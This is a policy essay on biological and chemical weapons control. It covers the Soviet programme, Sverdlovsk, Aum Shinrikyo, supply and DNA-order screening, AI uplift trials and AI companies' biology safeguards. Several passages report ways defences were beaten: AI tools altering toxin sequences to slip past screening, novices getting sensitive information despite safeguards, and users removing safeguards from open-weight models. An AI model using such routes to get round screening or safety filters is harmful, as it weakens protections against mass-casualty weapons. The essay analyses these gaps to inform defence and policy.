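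The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. Around 1970 its leaders decided to rebuild the programme around genetic engineering, so Soviet officials were already planning to use the techniques for weapons when the biologists at Asilomar were debating how to keep altered bacteria from escaping by accident. A secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants in the whole programme. The civilian sites worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, and the ministries of health and agriculture.

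*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the fullest account of the motives. Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, interviewed many former participants, but nearly all of them had worked on the civilian side and had no access to high-level decisions. The official documents are also still secret, so the account below is partly inference.

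Many of the scientists credited the programme to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He is supposed to have said, perhaps apocryphally, that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". A defector who had heard about it from friends said that Ovchinnikov also sent the party leadership a memorandum modelled on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Several former colleagues thought he had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain funds and influence. The fission physicists had made this kind of appeal out of fear, but a scientist could evidently also use it to get funding.

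Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the army and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Some officers thought the programme was a waste because the country had nuclear weapons. Smirnov could answer that the Americans were probably applying the new biology in secret. This argument suited a General Staff used to copying American technology.

Many people in the Soviet programme may really have believed that the American programme continued. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists at secret laboratories that it did. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, but the health minister, who led the group, complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had encouraged the suspicion in the late 1960s with a deception campaign meant to suggest that it had a hidden programme,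 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

Wampler thinks the discovery of the CIA's stock also helped motivate the Soviets. It may have helped keep their programme going, but it came about four years after they decided to expand it. Zilinskas is also fairly sure that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had ended. Distrust probably explains why so many people went along with the Soviet programme better than why the leaders began it. American openness could not remove that distrust as long as a Soviet official could reply that the work had moved to a university or a private company, which no short tour could disprove.

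Because the convention was about to make the programme illegal, the Soviets classified it more highly than their nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners for a two-volume study of military strategy in which the words "biology" and "biological" never appear. Outsiders learned the programme's full extent only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme and admitted in 1992 that it had broken the convention. Under Vladimir Putin, officials went back to calling it defensive, and Russia's military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders.

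### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak nearly exposed the programme in 1979. Dozens of people died that April and May in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, but people can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or, rarely, breathing in the spores. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military microbiology facility in the city.

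Both stories were possible. Anthrax had occurred in the region's livestock since before 1917, and animals south of the city did fall ill that spring. In 1988 Soviet physicians visited the United States with figures for 96 patients. They said 79 had caught the disease by eating meat, and 64 of those had died, while the other 17 had skin infections and survived. Meselson had spent years asking to investigate. He and several colleagues thought the physicians' case was plausible but needed more evidence.

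Meselson got into Sverdlovsk only in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team had to reconstruct them. They started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, and interviewed survivors and relatives. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*).

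The team then asked where people had been during the day. They knew both the home and workplace of 66 patients (by coincidence, also the number who died). They mapped most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at their homes. Fifty-seven of the 66 fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them into it.

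The movements of five victims helped to fix the date. They lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended army reserve classes at a base next to the facility. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, so if they were infected at the base, it happened in the daytime that week. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April.

Weather records from the city's airport show that, between the first class and the first illness, the wind blew along the line of the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the readings showed a wind from that direction. Six villages where animals had died of anthrax lay on the same line, up to 50 km from the facility.

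Contaminated meat would have spread through the places where people bought food, which would not explain why the victims lined up with the wind on a single day. The timing also fit the official account poorly. Some papers mention a sheep slaughtered in late March, but the earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, a day after the first person fell ill. Russian pathologists had also published autopsy evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from the military facility during the day on 2 April.

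The map could not show why the spores were there, and the study left open what work the facility was doing and what had gone wrong. Officers there said they had been working on a vaccine, which the convention allows. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who had defected, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. Outsiders needed testimony from people like him, and Yeltsin's admission, to show that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

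Settling one question about one site therefore took an accident, the fall of a government and about fifteen years. Until then, a false official account had partly persuaded some of the best-qualified people outside the country.

### The failure of the inspection protocol

From 1995, members of the convention negotiated a supplementary protocol that would have added inspections. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants and accepted visits, and a member could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation. In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that the protocol could verify compliance and feared that it would expose defensive research and companies' confidential information. Many scientists and arms control specialists criticised the decision.

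There is a serious argument that compliance with a ban on biological weapons can't be verified. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material, but microbes multiply, so a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample, and records of what it holds prove little. Hospitals, breweries and drug companies use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme. And because the convention bans work based on its purpose, inspectors have to judge what the people in a laboratory intend to do.

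This argument is strongest for small hidden laboratories, but the Soviet programme had dozens of sites. Inspectors with a right to visit them could have compared a plant's size and staff with the medicines it sold, and interviewed the people who worked there. Meselson's team used gravestones, interviews and weather records to work out what had happened, without the facility's files. Inspectors already check chemical plants, which are also dual-use, under a separate treaty.

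The United States objected that the protocol was too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for everyone else. These objections are compatible, because routine visits would have fallen mainly on declared sites, where honest companies had secrets to lose. A cheat could work somewhere else, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme. The protocol's investigations were meant to deal with undeclared sites, but only after another country had become suspicious. The claim that biology can't be verified seems right about a few people in a rented building but exaggerated about a programme on the Soviet scale.

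### Where the convention stands in 2026

Members didn't return seriously to verification for 21 years. In 2022 they set up a group to study seven ways of strengthening the convention, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report's text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

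That percentage overstates how close inspections are. The draft would create one mechanism to follow developments in science and another to help countries cooperate. The passages on verification that delegates were still settling in August were about what future talks on it might cover, so even complete agreement would lead to more talks rather than to inspections.

The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December, with five working days to finish. In a video message, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to agree that week so that a conference of all members could adopt the report in 2027. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he complained that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, while AI and other advances make such weapons easier to obtain. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat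 who chaired the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates were already privately wondering whether another forum might work better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice.

### Promises about AI that nobody can check

The convention did establish a norm against biological weapons. No government today admits to having them, and even the Soviet Union lied about its programme rather than defend it. But governments follow a norm mainly because they fear being caught breaking it, and Soviet leaders had little reason to expect that they would be caught.

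Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation among rivals if they are patient and if someone detects and punishes cheating, as Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes in a review of the game theory. A simple version shows how much depends on detection. Suppose a party gains G a year by cheating until someone notices, and that the agreement then collapses, which costs the party L in every later year compared with keeping it. Let q be the chance of detection each year, and let δ be the value of next year relative to this year. Cheating does not pay if

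δ × q × L ≥ (1 − δ) × G

If δ is 0.9 and the gain equals the loss, a yearly detection chance q of about 11 per cent is enough, which modest inspections might achieve. If the gain is ten times the loss, the required chance is 111 per cent, so even certain detection would not deter a violation. If q is zero, no penalty is large enough.

In the Soviet case q was close to zero, and L was probably small as well, because the Americans had given up biological weapons as useless and were unlikely to resume. In AI the danger is a large G, because a developer or government that expects a secret lead to become permanent has a great deal to gain from one undetected violation. Dasdan compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions and rates the conditions for cooperation as worse on most of them, though the ratings are qualitative.

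How much outsiders can check depends on the promise:

| Promise | What outsiders can check now | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A public model refuses dangerous requests | Anyone with access can test it | Versions reserved for staff or selected customers |
| A company has paused training | Very little beyond its own statements | Whether other training continues |
| Training stays below a limit on computation | Chip purchases and large data centres, roughly | What the chips compute |
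| A government won't use AI to develop biological weapons | Almost nothing | The purpose of work in classified laboratories |

Only the first promise is easy to test. When OpenAI halted some of its training in August and September 2026, the public had to rely on the company's account. Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators, which would improve on that.

Companies are easier to watch than Biopreparat in one respect, because their employees can resign, join a competitor or talk to a journalist. No senior scientist defected from Biopreparat until seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. Hundreds of AI employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI research, but nearly a quarter of the early signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests that some feared the consequences of speaking openly. Protecting people who report broken promises may be one of the cheaper forms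 of verification.

Governments are much harder to check. Satellites and trade records may reveal a large data centre, but a ministry could rent computing power from an ordinary company and describe the work as medical research, much as the Soviet Union hid its weapons programme behind a pharmaceutical business. A treaty banning the use of AI for biological weapons would have the convention's central weakness in two places, because both the model and the laboratory have legitimate uses.

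An AI treaty without inspections would still be worth having if it made an openly run programme unacceptable, but leaving inspections for later would be unwise. The International Atomic Energy Agency started with limited inspection rights and gained stronger ones after it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors at the start and still has none, despite the exposure of the Soviet programme and 54 years of diplomacy.

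## Aum Shinrikyo and controls on chemical and biological supplies

In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, tried and failed to make biological weapons. It had neither the state protection nor the dozens of institutes that the Soviet biological weapons programme had. But it did make sarin, a nerve agent, and on 20 March 1995 its members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. People debating whether AI could help terrorists cause mass death often cite Aum because few private groups have tried as hard to cause it.

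### Money, recruits and a turn to violence

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind practitioner of acupuncture and Chinese medicine, founded Aum as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the group attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose. It had about 4,000 members by 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its senior members included a doctor and a virologist, and it could spend millions of dollars on weapons.

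The violence escalated gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. Members killed the dead man's best friend when he tried to leave, and later in 1989 they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Each crime made it harder for the dozen or so people in the inner circle to leave. Asahara had predicted an apocalypse since 1985. After Aum spent millions on a 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes, he seems to have decided to cause the apocalypse himself.

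Some of the group's plans were fantasy. Members searched Nikola Tesla's papers in Serbia for the design of an earthquake machine, and Aum bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium for a nuclear bomb. Its chemical and biological work had a sounder scientific basis.

### Why the biological effort failed

Most of what outsiders know about Aum's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study based on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who helped with the early research, writes that Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned these members in detail about biological weapons, because the chemical weapons had caused the casualties.

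Aum made serious attempts at two biological weapons, botulinum toxin and anthrax. The team estimates that Aum produced 450 tonnes of liquid for the botulinum weapon, which members sprayed from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The anthrax attacks of 1993 also harmed nobody, probably because Aum had only a vaccine strain.

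Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, put much of this down to tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't get from written instructions. Aum's chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained with viruses, not bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) launched the study (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A properly trained chemist, by contrast, can follow a recipe. Aum could also buy what it needed for sarin on the open market.

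Organisation probably mattered as much as skill. Aum tested its supposed botulinum toxin on mice, which stayed healthy. A competent group would have stopped to find out why, but Aum carried on. Its leaders often exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara, and there were too few of them for the work, since the same people ran the programmes and drove the trucks. Bleek concludes that several obstacles would each have defeated the biological effort, so we can't tell from this case how well a lack of tacit knowledge would stop a better-run group.

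Aum eventually succeeded with sarin largely because it kept trying. "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error," according to a passage from the study quoted by Fox News. Even a clumsy interruption can therefore help. In autumn 1990, police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum wrongly thought a raid was imminent and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police didn't know about. It did not return to biological weapons until 1992.

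### The warnings police missed

In June 1994, nine months before the Tokyo attack, Aum released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. Seven people died that year and an eighth in 2008. The local police focused their suspicion on a resident. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, the senior police official overseeing the investigation, describes what the authorities then learned.

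By August the police knew that the injured included a judge hearing a civil case about Aum, and that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. In September they heard of a complaint that fumes near an Aum site had killed vegetation. They took soil samples in October, and on 16 November the national police laboratory found traces of sarin in them.

The police still took four months to act. Only three regional forces had jurisdiction. The National Police Agency wanted to send Tokyo's elite investigators, but they had no case because Aum had committed no known crime in Tokyo. Officials also worried about their officers' safety and needed protective clothing from the military. In February 1995 Aum members kidnapped a man in Tokyo, and he died. This gave the Tokyo police grounds for a search, and they planned the raid for 22 March. Aum attacked the subway two days earlier,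 apparently as a diversion. It may have been tipped off, since six of its followers were serving in the Tokyo police.

The soil test was strong evidence and seems to have convinced the people who saw it, but they lacked an agreed plan and a single body with the authority to carry one out. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until April 1995, when parliament passed one within weeks of the attack.

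### The Chemical Weapons Convention

An obvious way to stop a group like Aum is to keep it from buying the supplies it needs. The main relevant treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. Its 193 members promise never to make, hold or use chemical weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the biological treaty, defines a weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity suit that purpose. The ban therefore covers new poisons automatically. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy. The convention's lists did not then include Novichoks, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Members added them the following year.

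The lists, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look:

| Schedule | Chemicals | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Weapon ingredients and some toxic chemicals with limited commercial uses | Plants above set amounts declare their activity and admit inspectors |
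| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used in making plastics | Plants declare larger amounts, and inspectors visit a selection |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons normally inspects about 240 industrial sites a year. Inspectors compare a plant's records with its equipment and stocks, and can take samples. A member country can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country at short notice, though none did in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

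The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well for weapons that governments declare, but less well for those they hide. By July 2023, member governments had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes, under inspectors' supervision. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017.

Factory inspections would not have found Aum's weapons plant, because the cult would not have declared it. More relevant are the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirements that members criminalize chemical weapons for everyone on their territory and control trade in the listed chemicals. Anderljung and Hazell point out that the related export rules mostly cover the chemicals and their ingredients, not information about toxicity. No private group has since carried out a nerve agent attack on the scale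 of Tokyo's, but this can't be credited entirely to the controls, because very few groups have tried.

### Checking who buys explosive ingredients

Sellers of explosive ingredients face a harder version of the problem because most of their customers are harmless. Since 2021, European Union rules have barred shops from selling the more dangerous forms of certain chemicals to the public, unless the buyer has a licence, which countries may choose to issue. Sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. To spot them, sellers have to judge whether an order makes sense for the buyer, as a large fertiliser order does for a farmer.

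Two cases from 2011 show why reports of suspicious purchases need prompt follow-up. In the United States, a chemical supplier told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and a freight company separately alerted the police. Agents found that he was planning to build a bomb, and a court sentenced him to life in prison. In Norway, Anders Breivik set up a farm business as cover for buying fertiliser, then killed 77 people with a bomb and guns. Customs officers had already given the security service his name because of a small order from a Polish chemical seller, but nobody followed it up in time.

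Deterrence is harder to observe than detection, but Aum provides some evidence of it. According to Bleek, the group avoided ordering bacteria from the collections that supply scientists, presumably because investigators could have traced the order. It turned to less reliable sources instead and probably never obtained a dangerous strain. Fear of being traced may therefore have done more than the police to stop Aum's biological programme.

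### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can now send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them, instead of having to get the material from a living organism or another laboratory. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of genes from dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, its staff check who the customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose. Many of the largest companies have done this voluntarily since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

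Tests of the system have been discouraging. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI design tools could alter the sequences of toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers then released updates that caught most of the altered sequences. Both tests were attempts by specialists to defeat screening, so they don't show how often it would catch or deter a less skilled buyer.

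American law still doesn't require companies to screen. A 2024 federal policy would have required researchers with government grants to buy only from companies that did, but an executive order in May 2025 put it on hold. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to require companies to check both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the rule would cover every company selling to American customers, and compliance would be tested by audits and deliberate attempts to get forbidden orders past screening.

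The text of the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a broader biosecurity policy. AIP's legislative tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action beyond the bill's introduction. A competing House bill would support only voluntary standards, and its sponsors present this approach as security "without regulation", according to the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

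The case for compulsory screening is mainly economic. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that screens carefully may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a dangerous customer needs only one careless supplier.

### Controlled studies of AI uplift

Aum might have had more success with biological weapons if a patient bacteriologist had advised it, and AI might now fill that role. Researchers test this by giving some people AI and others only the internet, then measuring the difference in how well the two groups do, which is called uplift.

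*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. Half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

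Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded in growing human cells, against 55.3 per cent of those without. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a moderate one. With only nine successes, the results fit anything from a 76 per cent fall in the completion rate to a rise of 2.6 times. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had expected far more people to finish. So had the 77 forecasters and experts surveyed by Parry,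 Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, who on average predicted that 27 per cent would finish with AI and 12 per cent without.

The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them, which means many participants were not using them as well as they could. Nearly 90 per cent said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

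Later company trials have mostly tested planning. In an Anthropic virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, participants without the model scored 0.27 on average and those with its most capable setup scored 0.68, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

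Reflection ran the comparison to judge Beam's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what is already available. This measure is sensible for one release but can mislead over a series. If each new model gave 10 per cent more help than the last, no single release would look alarming, but ten releases would multiply the help by 2.6.

### Is practical skill still a barrier?

Sceptics can point out that both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't. Participants with AI also lost some confidence in it over the weeks. A real attacker would face a harder job than the participants did, because the researchers supplied a stocked laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, still counts limited tacit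 knowledge and experimental skill among the significant barriers for non-experts.

Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that designs biological tests for AI, think this argument lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years, but they argue that an attacker may not need that ability. Hong's trial partly supports them, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

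A second SecureBio analysis, done with the research organisation RAND, examined the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that flawed plans explain many of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill. The original study recorded 56 people as having asked for the right pieces, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) finished the task. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and some chose the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the lab work itself may have been as high as 41 per cent.

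The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. The 41 per cent is probably somewhat inflated, because people who picked the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, part of what looked like a human limitation was a fault in the software, and developers have been fixing such faults quickly. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites research in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA.

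However, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models had improved at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The largest laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and no one has repeated it with current ones, so both sides are extrapolating.

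A good adviser could have told Aum what its failed mouse tests meant, but Asahara's followers had reasons to ignore bad news from any source. AI may do more for a smaller, better-disciplined group. Aum needed many helpers, and a follower tipped off the police. Someone who uses software instead of recruits has fewer people who might inform on them. Trained biologists may also gain more from some tools than novices do, which the novice trials don't measure. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how experts can use AI agents to test many more biological designs than before.

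### How AI companies check their users

AI companies now make some of the same checks as chemical suppliers. When Claude Fable 5 receives a biology request that its filters flag as risky, the system switches the conversation to a less capable model. The first filters also caught many ordinary health and study questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these switches by about 85 per cent. The company also sells its strongest models in two forms. According to its *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of protection. This resembles the European rules on explosives, which let professionals buy products that the public can't.

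Companies also look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The company said that sophisticated users exploit the overlap with legitimate biology to keep "a kind of 'plausible deniability'" (Fox Business, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*). *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Gounder notes that no law required the company to do this.

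Such monitoring is difficult because AI models have so many users. Suppose 100 million people use a model and 100 of them are planning a biological attack. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would flag 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. DNA companies have far fewer customers, most of them at laboratories with an address and a reputation, so their staff can investigate a larger share of the alarms.

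| | Chemical and DNA suppliers | AI companies that host their models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider can check | The order, the buyer and the delivery address | Conversations, and identity if the company asks for it | Almost nothing after the download |
| Typical customers | Businesses and laboratories | The general public | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Response to a suspicious user | Refuse the order and tell the police | Block the answer, close the account and tell the authorities | None, since the user runs the model |
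| Main way round | A supplier that doesn't check | Innocent-looking questions, or another model | None needed once the user removes the safeguards |

Open-weight models are the largest gap. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If that holds for biology, a hosted model's safeguards keep a new ability from a determined user for only about four months. They still catch careless users and produce leads for investigators, but they can't remain the main defence for years.

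Controls on supplies apply whichever AI model an attacker consults. Someone who gets flawless advice from a downloaded model still has to obtain DNA, chemicals or a living sample, usually from a supplier. As models get better at providing the knowledge Aum lacked, preventing attacks depends more on those suppliers, which strengthens the case for compulsory DNA screening.

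## Bird flu experiments, mirror life and limits on pathogen research

Companies that screen DNA orders need to know which sequences are dangerous, and biologists sometimes learn this by making a dangerous organism. In 2011 two laboratories did this with bird flu. People argued first over who should read the results, then over whether anyone should run such experiments at all.

### The request for redacted papers

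The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Scientists worried that it might evolve to do so. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier told a conference that his result was "very bad news", and journalists eagerly covered what he called "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

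US officials sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on legitimate biology that someone could misuse. The board had no power over either journal. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the members thought the danger of misuse outweighed the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring wild birds. They worried less about accidents in laboratories that might copy the work.

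The chair said the board did not intend to keep the details from anyone with a legitimate need. A health ministry tracking an outbreak, for example, would want to know which mutations to look for. The board was proposing selective disclosure, in which everyone learns the conclusion but only people with a good reason get the details. American physicists had done this with fission papers in 1940, but they were a small group in one country, whereas flu researchers work all over the world and depend on other countries for virus samples.

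### Why the board reversed itself

In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised papers with more information about how the viruses spread. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

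The board recommended publication partly because it decided that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. One of the researchers said they had been able to explain that wild strains needed very few mutations to spread between ferrets, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. If so, the details were more useful to people watching for those mutations in birds.

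But Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said there was no good international way to pass the details to people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". CTV News reports that a board member said the board would have preferred to stick to redaction.

American export law was a further obstacle to cutting details from the papers and sharing those details privately with foreign health officials. Export controls apply when someone withholds scientific information for security reasons, and CTV News concludes that they would have made it impossible to share the missing data.

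The new evidence may have been enough to persuade the board to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, which no one voted against. The lack of a workable alternative probably mattered more in the decision on Fouchier's. In April the board urged the government to create a system of controlled access. Michael Osterholm, a dissenting member, complained that the board's recommendations "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

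A working system would have needed someone to decide who could receive the details, a legal way to send them abroad and some way to stop recipients from forwarding them. All that is hard to arrange in a few months, with two finished papers waiting and the main result already in the newspapers. The United States had no general policy on research that creates or enhances pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, so nobody had faced these questions before the experiments began.

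### From a moratorium to a funding ban

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues defended their research but agreed to stop trying to make H5N1 spread more easily in mammals for 60 days. The pause lasted a year. Unlike the biologists of 1974, they stopped after completing the experiments that had caused the alarm, and they decided for themselves when to resume. The US government meanwhile began writing its own rules, which it has since replaced several times:

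| Date | Measure | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Researchers' moratorium | Making H5N1 spread more easily in mammals | The signers ended it after a year |
| October 2014 | Federal funding pause | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals | The health department ended its part in December 2017 |
| December 2017 | Health department review | Enhancing a pathogen until it is likely to be highly contagious and highly virulent in people | Four proposals went through review in seven years |
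| May 2024 | Government-wide review policy | A broader set of pathogens, with no exemption for vaccine research | An executive order overtook it |
| May 2025 | Executive order | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | NIH suspended dozens of grants |
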